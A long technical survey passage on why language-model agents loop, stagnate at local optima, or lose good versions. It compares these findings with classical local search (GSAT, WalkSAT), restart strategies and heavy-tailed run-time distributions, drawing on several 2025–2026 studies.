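Because the student can't tell the hard actions apart, a higher temperature raises the probability of all four equally. The right one's probability never exceeds 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the teacher. Suppose that every other choice leads back to the same decision. At a temperature of 1, the student then needs an average of 1/0.175, or about 5.7, attempts to choose the right action, four times as many as the teacher, which needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

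Pipis and colleagues found a similar drawback on the star graph, in a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal in about 72% of problems, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it within the same limit.

In the task with five equally good paths, a higher temperature worked much better because the model's errors were small and a little randomness could overcome them. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were about as long as the teacher's (29.56 versus 29.92 tokens).

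Raising the temperature therefore works well when the model's probabilities are nearly right, but poorly when the model gives the right step far too little probability. The OpenThinker3 models appear to have this larger error. Higher temperatures removed most of their looping on AIME problems, but their responses were still much longer than their teacher model's.

### How repetition feeds itself

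Whatever starts a text loop, the repeated text makes it harder to leave. Language models are good at copying from their context. When a model writes the opening words of a phrase that appeared earlier, the rest of the phrase becomes more probable. This helps the model repeat a file name correctly, but each repetition of a sentence also gives it another example to copy.

Pipis and colleagues showed that very little training data can strengthen this effect. They replaced one in a thousand of their training walks with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the root. At the beginning of a walk, the model trained on this data behaved much like the original. But once it had gone back and forth for a while, its probability of doing so again rose towards 1, while the original model's probability stayed roughly constant. Ordinary training text may have a similar effect, since it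 is likely to include some passages that repeat many times.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied what happens inside larger models. They built LoopBench, 700 problems of seven types that tend to cause text loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguish numerical loops, where the model repeats a string of digits, from statement loops, where it repeats whole sentences. To count as a numerical loop, the loop must be longer than 500 tokens, because no LoopBench problem asks for more than 500 digits.

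In the two models examined closely, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, the entropy of the next token (the model's uncertainty about it) fell sharply towards zero when a loop began. The model's internal activations also became more alike from one round of the loop to the next. After many rounds, the activations for a given word were almost identical to those in the round before.

Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Both models gave most of their attention to the very first tokens and the most recent ones. During a loop, the recent tokens are repetitions, so the model predicts the next token largely from repeated text. It therefore behaves a little like a model with a short memory, even though the earlier text is still in its context. But they only measured attention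 during loops and did not test whether changing it would end them, so the strong attention to repeated text could be partly a result of the loop.

They also found that reasoning can become circular before the wording does. They averaged the activations for each sentence and grouped sentences with similar averages into 200 clusters. Before a statement loop, the text began to cycle through the same few clusters while its sentences still differed in wording. A detector based on the activations could often predict the word-for-word repetition more than 40 sentences ahead.

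Many sentences in this early phase expressed doubt and began with words such as "Wait" or "But". Such words were most frequent and received the most attention just before a loop started. Duan and colleagues infer that statement loops usually begin when a model can't solve a problem but keeps trying.

Numerical loops can begin when a calculation correctly produces a long run of repeating digits, such as a row of zeros, that soon fills the recent context. The model then continues the pattern after it should have stopped. Some numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.

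Duan and colleagues did not test agents, but an agent could have the same trouble if it asked for the same information in different words. A rule that checks only for identical calls would miss these reworded requests.

### How the record of a failure can make it more likely to recur

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and the error message to the context so that the model will avoid the same mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this works on six small models, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

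Let C be the context before a failed call a, and let o be the resulting error message. Write π(a | C) for the probability that the model writes the call a in context C. The corrective gain of the record is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where the last term uses the context after the harness has added the call and the error message. If G is positive, the record made the failed call less likely. If G is negative, the record made it more likely.

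The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools, including a calendar and a contact list. Gumaan made the failed calls by changing correct ones, for instance by leaving out an argument or misspelling a tool's name, rather than using the models' own errors, so that every model faced the same mistakes.

The gain was negative for all six models. It averaged −17.38 in natural logarithms, or −1.03 per token of the call, so the record made each token about 2.8 times as probable. Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, one of them correct. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding never produced the failed call before the failure, but did so in 19% of cases afterwards. Almost all of these repeats came from three models in the SmolLM2 family, and two of the other models never repeated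 the call exactly.

The record could have this effect because it contains the text of the call, or because of what the error message means. To separate the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note, n, that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. This splits the change into two terms that add up to −G:

copying term = log π(a | C, a, n) − log π(a | C)

meaning term = log π(a | C, a, o) − log π(a | C, a, n).

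The copying term averaged 14.50 and the meaning term 2.84, so the text of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term should have been negative, since an error message is a reason not to repeat a call. It may have been positive because many of the error messages repeated the tool's name and arguments.

In a second test, the models had to repair short Python programs, and the error messages came from Python itself. Here the meaning term was slightly negative, so the meaning of the messages did make the models slightly less likely to repeat a faulty program. But the copying term was far larger, so overall the models still became more likely to repeat it.

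Further variations support this explanation. Making the error message shorter or more detailed had no clear effect. Quoting the failed call in the message raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.71, and recording a second failure of the same call raised it by 3.33. Replacing the failed call in the record with a different but similar one lowered the log-probability of the original call by 13.71. The models were therefore responding mainly to the exact text of the call.

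Very small models repeat calls after a failure, and so do much more capable ones. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash often repeated a call after an error or an empty result. When it chose its calls one step at a time, it repeated at least one call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering datasets. When it planned further ahead, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. The comparison does not show that copying caused the repetition, because it changed how the agent planned, not what its context contained.

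### Why a record prevents some repeats and encourages others

Gumaan found that the record of a call encouraged a repeat. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which Qwen3-8B repeated a call far more often after they removed the record of that call.

The experiments differ in model size, task and type of call. Qwen3-8B has almost five times as many parameters as the largest model in Gumaan's tests, and larger models within a family showed a weaker copying effect. Chen and colleagues used completed calls, after which an agent can usually move on to the next step. After a failed call, the agent still has to do the step, and the correct call often looks very similar to the failed one.

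The most important difference is probably who chose the call. When the model chose it, removing the record roughly restores the context that led to that choice. In Gumaan's main test, the models would rarely have made the mistaken calls themselves, as the initial share of 0.06 shows. Removing the record therefore returns the model to a context in which the call was already unlikely.

On this account, a record of a past call always has two opposing effects. It makes a repeat more likely by giving the model text to copy, and less likely by showing that the model has already made the call. The second effect matters most for calls the model would otherwise choose again.

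Gumaan also ran an experiment that supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 24 office tasks and chose its own calls by greedy decoding. With the usual record, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failed actions. When the harness deleted each failed step from the record, 80% were. Deletion increased repetition here too, even though the model was very small and the deleted calls had failed. Neither model size nor the type of call can therefore fully explain the conflict.

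The 80% is close to the maximum of 83%, because each run had at most six steps and an agent that made the same failing call at every step would score five out of six. With greedy decoding, deleting the failed step produces the cycle described earlier, in which the same context recurs.

This evidence comes from only one model on a small number of tasks. A better test would give one model both its own calls and calls chosen by someone else, with some of each failing and some succeeding.

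### Settling too early on the best action so far

An agent may also repeat an action because that action has worked better than the few others it has tried. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game with ten buttons. Each button gives a random reward, and some give more than others on average. The model receives its earlier choices and rewards as input, and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can.

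Pressing the same button again can give a different reward each time, so it is not a loop in the sense used for tool calls. It is often the right choice, but only after the player has tried enough of the other buttons. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried four of the ten buttons on average, while the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried six or seven. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses, so if they hadn't tried the best button by then, they usually didn't find it.

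Schmied and colleagues also showed the models histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when that button's reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it still strongly favoured the button with the best reward so far.

The largest model could usually work out which button to press, but it often pressed a different one. The researchers asked it to use a standard method that scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons pressed less often, and then to press the button with the highest score. The model identified that button correctly in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time.

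The 27-billion-parameter model did much better when the researchers had every button pressed once at the start. It then came close to the performance of the standard method, so it could use information well once it had it. A small extra reward for trying new buttons during training also raised the share of buttons the model tried from 50% to 70%.

These models date from 2024, and the game is much simpler than most agent tasks. The closest equivalent in software work would be an agent that keeps adjusting its first partly successful fix and never tries a different approach.

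### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family, while Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size. The table shows both teams' results for DeepSeek and Qwen models. A dash means the team did not test that model.

| Model | AIME, all text loops (Pipis and colleagues) | LoopBench, statement loops (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench, numerical loops (Duan and colleagues) |
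|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | – | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 5.8% | 24.3% |

The two teams' percentages are not directly comparable because the teams used different decoding settings, which strongly affect how often a model loops. The AIME figures are for greedy decoding. The LoopBench figures are for a temperature of 0.6 and a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 49% of its AIME responses under greedy decoding, but in 6.7% of its responses to AIME 2025 problems under the LoopBench settings.

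Statement loops become less common as models get larger in both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues. Numerical loops do not consistently decline with size, and in the Qwen3 family they become more common. Training also makes a large difference, as Qwen3-8B has far fewer statement loops than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model four times its size. A comparison that mixes model families and both kinds of loop can therefore hide the effect of size.

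A likely reason for the difference is that statement loops often begin when a model can't find the next step, and a larger model can find it more often. Numerical loops begin in calculations where repeating the recent digits is correct for a while, so greater ability may not help as much. With only three models per family on LoopBench, this explanation is plausible but not established. It does fit the results for two leading models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their reasoning modes, both looped on about 5% of LoopBench problems, and nearly all of those loops were numerical.

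Copying also seems to weaken as models grow. The preference for the most frequent button fell from 96% in the smallest Gemma 2 model to 14% in the largest, and Gumaan found less copying in the larger models of each family. A trend line through Gumaan's six models suggests that failure records would stop encouraging repeats at about 38 billion parameters. But leaving out one model can shift that estimate to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, so the line doesn't reliably predict how larger models behave.

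Tool calls show a similar pattern when the harness compresses the history. In the CodeGym tests by Chen and colleagues, the largest of the three Qwen3 models looped less often under compression than the other two.

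## New attempts without progress: local optima and plateaus

An agent can stop making progress without repeating a single call. The same thing can happen in classical local search. In satisfiability problems, where stagnation is easy to measure, a search can spend most of its moves making no progress.

### How GSAT and WalkSAT spend their moves

Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, introduced GSAT, a hill climber that must move at every step. It starts with random values for the variables, then repeatedly flips the variable that leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied, breaking ties at random. If no flip reduces the number of unsatisfied clauses, GSAT makes one that leaves it unchanged, called a sideways move, or, if there is none, the flip that increases it least. GSAT solved random problems about ten times as large as those the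 systematic methods of the time could handle.

Gent and Walsh found in *An Empirical Analysis of Search in GSAT* that a run has two phases. The number of broken clauses falls quickly in the first. In the second, which is much longer, the search moves across plateaus and improves only occasionally. On random problems, the average score seems to approach its final level exponentially, so each further gain takes more flips than the last.

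GSAT performs far worse without the sideways moves, which let it wander across a bench (a plateau next to a better candidate) until it finds an exit. Frank and colleagues point out that this can take a long time if the bench is large or has few exits.

If every candidate around the plateau is worse, sideways moves can't help, and GSAT wanders until it runs out of flips. It makes a harmful flip only at an isolated candidate with no sideways moves, such as 0000 in the earlier example, and its next step may lead straight back. *Noise Strategies for Improving Local Search* (Selman, Kautz and Cohen, 1994) compares three ways of escaping. Simulated annealing accepts worse candidates with a probability that shrinks during the run. Random noise occasionally flips any variable. A mixed random walk, which worked best, occasionally flips a variable from a broken clause and otherwise follows GSAT.

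A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a problem has 100 variables, and the current candidate differs from a solution in three of them. Flipping a random variable has a 3% chance of moving closer to that solution. But the solution satisfies every clause, so each broken clause contains at least one of the three wrong variables. If a broken clause has three variables, flipping one of its variables at random has at least a one-in-three chance of moving closer.

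*Diversification and Determinism in Local Search for Satisfiability* (2005) describes WalkSAT, which repeatedly picks a random broken clause and flips one of its variables. It usually flips the variable that breaks the fewest other clauses, but sometimes it chooses one at random. The search can get stuck with too little randomness and lose its progress with too much, and the best amount varies by problem.

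An agent has no such guarantee. A failing test shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't narrow the fault down to three places.

### How the moves and the score shape the landscape

Whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on the search method as well as the problem. In the four-variable example, 0000 is a local optimum for single flips. If the search can flip two variables at once, it can go from 0000 to 1001, which also breaks one clause, and from there to the solution, 1111. However, it then has more neighbours to check. With 1,000 variables, there are 1,000 single flips and 500,500 ways to flip one or two variables.

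A different score can also remove a local optimum. In *An Empirical Study of Greedy Local Search for Satisfiability Testing*, Selman and Kautz gave each clause a weight and raised the weights of clauses that were still broken at the end of a try. Suppose a flip repairs one clause but breaks two others. If all three have a weight of 1, the score gets worse, from 1 to 2. Once the first clause's weight has risen to 3, the same flip improves the score from 3 to 2. Weights greatly improved GSAT's results on structured problems, which are less uniform than random ones.

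The same reasoning applies to agents, although nobody can map their landscape. Suppose the web-shop program has two faults, and the failing test passes only when both are fixed. Fixing one leaves the score at eleven passing tests, so a harness that keeps only changes that raise the score would discard the fix. A score based on the difference between the expected and actual price might show that the fix helped. Frank and colleagues expect plateaus in combinatorial problems with discrete scores, such as a count of passing tests, but think them unlikely when the score can take any real value.

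### Flat curves in long runs

Deep research agents answer difficult questions by searching a collection of documents many times. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these agents on three datasets. To measure accuracy throughout each run, they asked the agent for its best answer at every step, in a side branch that didn't affect the main run.

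Accuracy could be measured only on BrowseComp-Plus, because its answers are short and easy to check. Four of the agents came close to their final accuracy after several steps, then went on searching with little benefit. AgentCPM-Explore levelled off early too, but tended to stop once it had the right answer. GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR kept improving gradually. In one example, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent didn't give it until step 23.

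An agent that has the right answer but doesn't recognise it has reached the goal, not a local optimum. A flat accuracy curve combines such runs with runs that never find the answer.

Soudani and colleagues then added a controller that could tell an agent to continue, change course or stop. The controller tracked how many of the question's requirements the agent had covered, how many of the latest documents were new, how much the query had changed, and whether the query was still on topic. With the controller, agents made 14 fewer searches on average on BrowseComp-Plus, and accuracy rose by an average of 3%, so many of the original searches were unnecessary. The averages don't separate the benefit of stopping sooner from that of searching better.

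*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar curves on tasks whose rules the agent has to discover. In Turn On Lights, the agent toggles one light at a time until all are on, but a light responds only if other lights meet a hidden condition. In Repo System, the agent installs packages until a software project runs, and each installation can change or remove other packages. More than 15 models attempted 30 tasks of each type, four times each, with up to 200 steps for the lights and 120 for the packages.

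Most models solved few more tasks after an early phase. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best on Turn On Lights, succeeding in 44% of its runs, compared with 82% for people. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what the best models can do now.

Part of the flattening is unavoidable because the curves combine many tasks, and as agents finish the easy ones, only the hard ones remain. Agents' behavior during the flat stretch is better evidence of why they are stuck than the flattening itself.

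### What agents try when progress stops

Soudani and colleagues recorded whether each retrieved document was relevant and whether the agent had already seen it. They define the novelty of a search as the share of its documents that no earlier search returned. Over the first 20 steps, all the agents retrieved fewer new documents and more ones they had already seen, and they eventually stopped finding new relevant documents.

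Soudani and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to escape local optima created by the first relevant evidence they find. Agents may also find fewer new relevant documents as they search because each question has a fixed number of them, and fewer remain after each find. This decline points to a local optimum only if there are relevant documents left to find.

Xu and colleagues read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per run. In 38 runs, the agent explored too little and settled on a poor strategy. In 27, it failed to use information it had already collected. It repeated invalid actions in only 13 and planned badly in two. One kind of error occurs when a light needs light 2 on and light 1 off. An agent that succeeds just after turning on light 2 may conclude that only light 2 matters, and then fail whenever light 1 is on.

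Xu and colleagues define the loop ratio as the share of actions that repeat the previous action in the same state without making progress. Models with higher loop ratios solved fewer tasks, but looping may not have caused the failures, since a weak model could be prone to both.

Near-copies of earlier attempts lie between exact repetition and new work. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, measure them with a stagnation score. If x_i is the text of the agent's thought and action at turn i, the score is

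S_i = max sim(x_i, x_j) over all j < i,

where sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1. One version compares wording and another compares meaning. In a third version, a language model judges directly whether the turn makes progress.

Cao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a teacher and trained three small Qwen3 models on its runs, 3,000 on mathematics problems and 3,000 on questions that need web research. The students stagnated more than the teacher, and the gap was wider for smaller models and later turns. The students' wording score approached 0.9 in places. In one run, a student kept issuing similar web searches after earlier ones had failed to find the information.

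The score measures resemblance, so it can be high even when an agent is making progress. An agent that resubmits a long program with its one faulty line corrected scores close to 1. The maximum also tends to rise during a run because there are more earlier turns to compare with. Cao and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gap between student and teacher. The three versions of the score agreed closely, with correlations above 0.92, so the near-copies in these runs seem to have been mostly unproductive.

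They then trained students to prefer the teacher's runs to their own, with a stronger correction when a student stagnated more than the teacher. Across eight small models, stagnation fell and success rates rose. But the correction was also stronger for wrong answers, so the higher success rates may not come from reduced stagnation alone.

### Good versions found and then lost

A hill climber that accepts only improvements always ends with the best candidate it has found, but an agent's working version can get worse. *InferenceBench* (2026) measured the difference between agents' best and final versions by asking them to build a fast server for Mistral-7B, a small language model. Fifteen agent configurations each made three runs at each of four goals, for 180 runs in total, with two hours and one graphics processor per run. The score was the speed-up over a basic server, and a run without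 a valid final server scored 1.

The agents could name many useful techniques but tried few. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, came up in 96% of transcripts. Yet 94% of runs ended with the same serving program, vLLM, and in the median run, the agent tried only one set of non-default options for it. When agents restarted the server, they kept the same options 81% of the time.

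The table compares the best agent result for each goal with results from automatic tuning programs, which search through settings without a language model. "Best version measured" is the fastest valid server found at any point in a run, even if the agent later replaced or broke it.

| Goal | Best final agent server | Best version measured by an agent | Best tuning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait for the first token | 3.69 | 7.84 | 5.06 |
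| Fast generation of later tokens | 12.03 | 18.07 | 15.23 |
| Many requests at once | 33.93 | 37.21 | 89.00 |
| Balance of all three | 3.66 | 4.40 | 6.10 |

For the first two goals, agents found faster servers than the tuning programs did, but failed to keep them. Claude Opus 4.6 would have doubled its overall score, from 3.89 to 7.77, by submitting the best version from each run. For the other two goals, the agents never found a server as good as the tuning programs' best. The comparison favours the tuning programs somewhat, because the researchers had already chosen the serving software and listed the settings to search.

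The researchers also looked for agents that returned to an earlier working version. None of the 63 runs they examined clearly went back to an earlier, simpler configuration. However, they examined only runs without a valid score, and an agent that restored a working server would probably have received one, so this result can't show how rare such returns are in general.

More time didn't solve the problem, as Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.37 with two hours and 3.24 with eight, partly because more of the longer runs ended in a failed or invalid server. Stricter instructions helped one of the two agents tested much more than the other. The agents had to change one thing at a time, log every result and keep the last 15 minutes for checks. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced a valid server in 11 of 12 runs instead of 5, and its score rose from 2.25 to 8.61. GPT-5.4, which was already fairly reliable, improved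 only from 5.08 to 5.51.

### Whether a model that proposes good moves still needs the classical remedies

The tuning programs show the value of trying many settings and keeping the best. They don't show whether an agent should ever accept a worse candidate to escape a local optimum. Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested this by using Claude Opus 4.6 to propose the candidates. In the greedy version, the system kept a proposal only if it improved the score. In the simulated-annealing version, it also accepted a worse one with probability

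exp((m′ − m)/T),

where m is the current score, m′ is the new one, and T is a temperature that falls over time (unrelated to the temperature for choosing tokens). One task was to write rules that classify breast tumours. T started at 0.054 and fell by 30% per round. A proposal that got one more of the 114 validation cases wrong therefore had an 85% chance of acceptance in the first round and a 51% chance in the fifth.

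Greedy search reached an average accuracy of 95.9% on this task, compared with 94.1% for annealing, and needed half as many rounds. When tuning a classifier for census data, the other comparison, the two methods scored 0.9314 and 0.9313, where 1 is perfect, but annealing used about twice as many evaluations.

Li's explanation is that the model proposes candidates from a small region of sensible choices. If that region has only one peak, there are no valleys to cross, and accepting worse candidates only adds noise. On an image-recognition task, two of three greedy runs ended with the same values for all 16 settings, which fits this explanation. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

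Finding a single peak among the configurations a model tends to propose doesn't rule out a better one elsewhere. In the census task, a standard tuning program called CMA-ES found an unusual configuration that no agent proposed. It was no better than the best greedy run, so the agents' narrow range made little difference here, but it could matter more on an unfamiliar problem.

The evidence for greedy search is limited. Li compared it with annealing on only two of the four tasks, with three runs of each method. The difference on the tumour task is about two of the 114 test cases, and the difference on the census task is far too small to distinguish from chance. All the tasks use well-known datasets, so some of the good settings may have come from the model's training data.

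Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran a much larger experiment that kept the search method fixed and varied the model. Fifteen models worked on eight tasks, including finding short routes between cities and discovering equations. In each of 30 generations, the program gave the model some of the best candidates so far, and the model wrote ten new ones. Two runs per model and task produced 72,000 candidates in total.

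Models that did better on a task without search also tended to do better with it, but models with similar ability without search often had very different final results. The average novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final result. The rate at which a model improved on the best candidate so far explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability without search. This is partly a consequence of how the final result is defined, because all models started from the same candidates and the final result is the sum of these improvements.

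Success was also predicted by a less circular measure, how often a new candidate was better than the ones the model had just seen. Large changes were associated with poor results, but the association almost vanished once the analysis included this rate of improvement. Large changes therefore seem to do harm mainly because they are less likely to improve a candidate. Novelty helped only when the candidates in a generation were close together. On a 60-city route problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro narrowed its search around good routes, while Mistral-7B kept producing new routes without improving them.

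To test the effect directly, Zhang and colleagues had a second model write some of the candidates. It had similar starting ability but improved candidates less often. The larger its share of the candidates, the worse the results on the route and packing problems. The effect on writing prompts was weaker and less consistent. The second model may also have differed in other ways. All the models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

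Li found that one strong model did no worse without a classical remedy. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who never tested their evolutionary method against plain greedy search. Both experiments suggest that an informed model gains most from small improvements to good candidates. Similarly, in the 1994 comparison of random moves, flipping only variables in broken clauses worked better than flipping any variable.

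On familiar problems with few settings, a strong model may therefore have little need to accept worse candidates. It still needs to keep its best version and try enough alternatives, and the agents in *InferenceBench* often did neither. A new source of proposals is worth trying when a model keeps returning to the same region, but it can worsen the results. When Li let OpenAI's Codex make all the decisions in the census task, the average fell to 0.9306.

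### Telling a local optimum from an impossible task

GSAT can find a solution but can't prove that none exists. If no setting satisfies every clause, GSAT moves around plateaus until it reaches its flip limit, just as it may on a solvable problem. An agent can face the same problem. Suppose one of the web shop's tests expects free postage on an order of exactly 50 euros, and another expects a charge. No program can pass all twelve tests, but the agent sees the same eleven passes as it would at a local optimum. Comparing the two tests would show that they conflict, which no further edit to the program could prove.

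A task can also be possible in principle but beyond a particular agent, because the agent lacks information, a tool or a skill. If the agent is at a local optimum, a new start, a wider choice of moves or a better way to score progress may help. If it lacks information, it should ask the user or search for the right document. If it lacks the skill, the task needs a stronger model or a person. If no solution exists, the agent should stop and explain why.

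Evidence from outside the run can separate these cases. Xu and colleagues designed every task to have a solution, and confirmed this for Turn On Lights by exhaustive search. They also ran the models with the hidden rules written out. The table gives the success rate, in percent, with the rules hidden and then with the rules given. In Energy Dispatch, a third type of task, the agent plans a power supply for 120 days while wind and solar output follows hidden cycles.

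| Model | Turn On Lights | Repo System | Energy Dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.2 → 100.0 | 65.8 → 96.7 | 30.0 → 16.7 |
| GPT-5 | 28.3 → 100.0 | 62.5 → 96.7 | 23.3 → 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 → 33.3 | 19.2 → 50.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 could solve every Turn On Lights task once they knew the rules, so the hard part was discovering the rules. Knowing the rules didn't help in Energy Dispatch, and the lower scores there may be due to chance. Something else must have held the models back in that task, such as having to balance cost, carbon emissions and a steady supply over 120 days.

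One success across separate attempts at a task proves that the agent can do it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed in 67 of its 120 Turn On Lights runs, but 39 of those failures were on tasks that it solved in another run, so trying those tasks again was sensible. The other 28 failures were on seven tasks that it never solved.

Repeated failure is weaker evidence than a success. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task in each independent attempt, it will fail four times in a row 41% of the time. The probability that it fails every time doesn't drop below 5% until the 14th attempt. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's four failures on each of those seven tasks therefore don't show that it couldn't solve them, and its perfect score with the rules suggests that it mainly lacked information. GLM-4-9B-Chat failed every task in the table even with the rules, so it probably needs to be replaced with a stronger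 model.

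## When restarting a search makes it faster

Whether a restart saves time depends on how much run lengths vary on the same problem. If new runs are independent of old ones, a short formula gives the average time a search takes with restarts.

### The expected cost of a search with restarts

Let T be the number of steps a run takes to find a solution without interruption. T varies from run to run because the search makes random choices. With a cutoff c, any run that hasn't finished after c steps stops, and a new run begins with fresh random choices.

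Each run then costs min(T, c) steps and succeeds with probability P(T ≤ c). Let M be the average total number of steps until a run succeeds. The first run costs E[min(T, c)] on average. With probability P(T > c) it fails, and the search is back at the beginning with another M steps to go on average. Therefore

M = E[min(T, c)] + P(T > c) × M,

and solving for M gives

M = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

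Suppose half of all runs take 10 steps and half take 1,000. Without restarts, the average is 505 steps. With a cutoff of 10 steps, every run takes 10 steps and half succeed, so the average total is 10/0.5 = 20 steps.

Whether restarting helps depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 9 steps, no run succeeds. With a cutoff of 100, the average run takes 55 steps and the whole search takes 110 on average. For any cutoff c from 10 to 999, the average total is c + 10 steps, so cutoffs in this range above 495 are slower than never restarting. At 999, the search abandons every long run one step before it would have finished, and the average total is 1,009 steps.

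Restarts also make very long searches rare. The probability that k runs in a row fail is P(T > c)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. In the example with a cutoff of 10, only about one search in a thousand needs more than 100 steps, compared with half of searches without restarts.

### When a fresh run is better than the current one

Restarts make no difference if T has an exponential distribution. With this distribution, the chance of finishing in the next moment is always the same, however long the run has already lasted. Throwing a die until it shows a six works the same way, since a long series of failures doesn't bring the six any closer. If the mean is μ, then

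E[min(T, c)] = μ(1 − e^(−c/μ)) and P(T ≤ c) = 1 − e^(−c/μ),

so M = μ for every cutoff.

Restarts slow a search down if a run becomes more likely to finish the longer it has lasted. Suppose run lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 100 steps, with a mean of 50. The formula gives M = 100 − c/2, so a cutoff of 50 raises the average to 75 steps and a cutoff of 10 raises it to 95. A run that has lasted 90 steps will finish within another 10, whereas a new run would take 50 on average.

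Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, sets out a general rule that he credits to van Moorsel and Wolter. If the mean is finite, a cutoff c saves time exactly when

E[T − c | T > c] > E[T].

The left side is the average time remaining for a run that has reached the cutoff, and the right side is the average length of a fresh run. In the first example, a run that has lasted 10 steps has 990 left, more than the 505 a fresh run takes on average. A run that has lasted 600 steps has only 400 left, so it should continue.

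Lorenz also gives a simple test: some cutoff helps whenever the mean run length is more than twice the median. With the median as the cutoff, each run lasts at most the median and at least half of the runs succeed, so the average total time is at most twice the median. Starkov and Belan (2022), in *Universal performance bounds of restart*, show that no smaller multiple of the median would work for every distribution. For example, if half of all runs take t steps and half take 3t, even the best cutoff gives an average of 2t, exactly twice the median. They compare this test with an older one, under which restarts help if the standard deviation exceeds the mean. Each test identifies cases that the other misses, and restarts can help even when neither condition is met.

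Even when restarting can help, the gain may be too small to matter. If run lengths are log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, restarting at some cutoff always helps in theory. But Lorenz found that the gain was marginal when the standard deviation of the logarithms was below about 0.8.

### Heavy tails in backtracking search

Restarting helps most when run times have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely long runs are far more common than under an exponential distribution. In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) reported such distributions in backtracking search, which gives a value to one variable at a time. When the search reaches a contradiction, it undoes its latest choice and tries the alternative. If every alternative fails, it undoes the choice before that. Unlike GSAT, it keeps track of what it has ruled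 out, so it can prove that a problem has no solution.

Gomes, Selman and colleagues studied this search on a grid puzzle in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000). The grid had 11 rows and 11 columns, with 30% of the cells already filled in. The program had to fill in the rest so that each of 11 symbols appeared exactly once in every row and column. The researchers had the program choose at random between options that looked equally good, then ran it 10,000 times on the same grid.

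On the grid, half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. The average run length never settled, however many runs were included, because an occasional very long run would change it. Results were similar for a school timetabling problem, where 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% were unfinished after a million.

They describe the long runs with a power law,

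P(T > x) ≈ C x^(−α),

where C and α are constants and a smaller α means a heavier tail. For this grid they estimated α at 0.47. In the tail, allowing ten times as many backtracks therefore leaves about a third of the unfinished runs still unfinished (10^(−0.47) ≈ 0.34). Under a power law with α at or below 1, the mean is infinite. A real grid has only finitely many combinations, so its mean is finite, but it can be so large that the difference has no practical importance.

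Gomes and colleagues attribute the long runs to early mistakes. In many problems, a few critical variables are hard to set, and the rest follow easily once those are right. A run that sets the critical variables well finishes almost at once. After a bad early choice, however, a run may have to search a huge subtree (all the combinations that follow from that choice) before it can undo the mistake. If 30 two-way choices remain below the bad one, the subtree can hold more than a billion combinations, none of them a solution.

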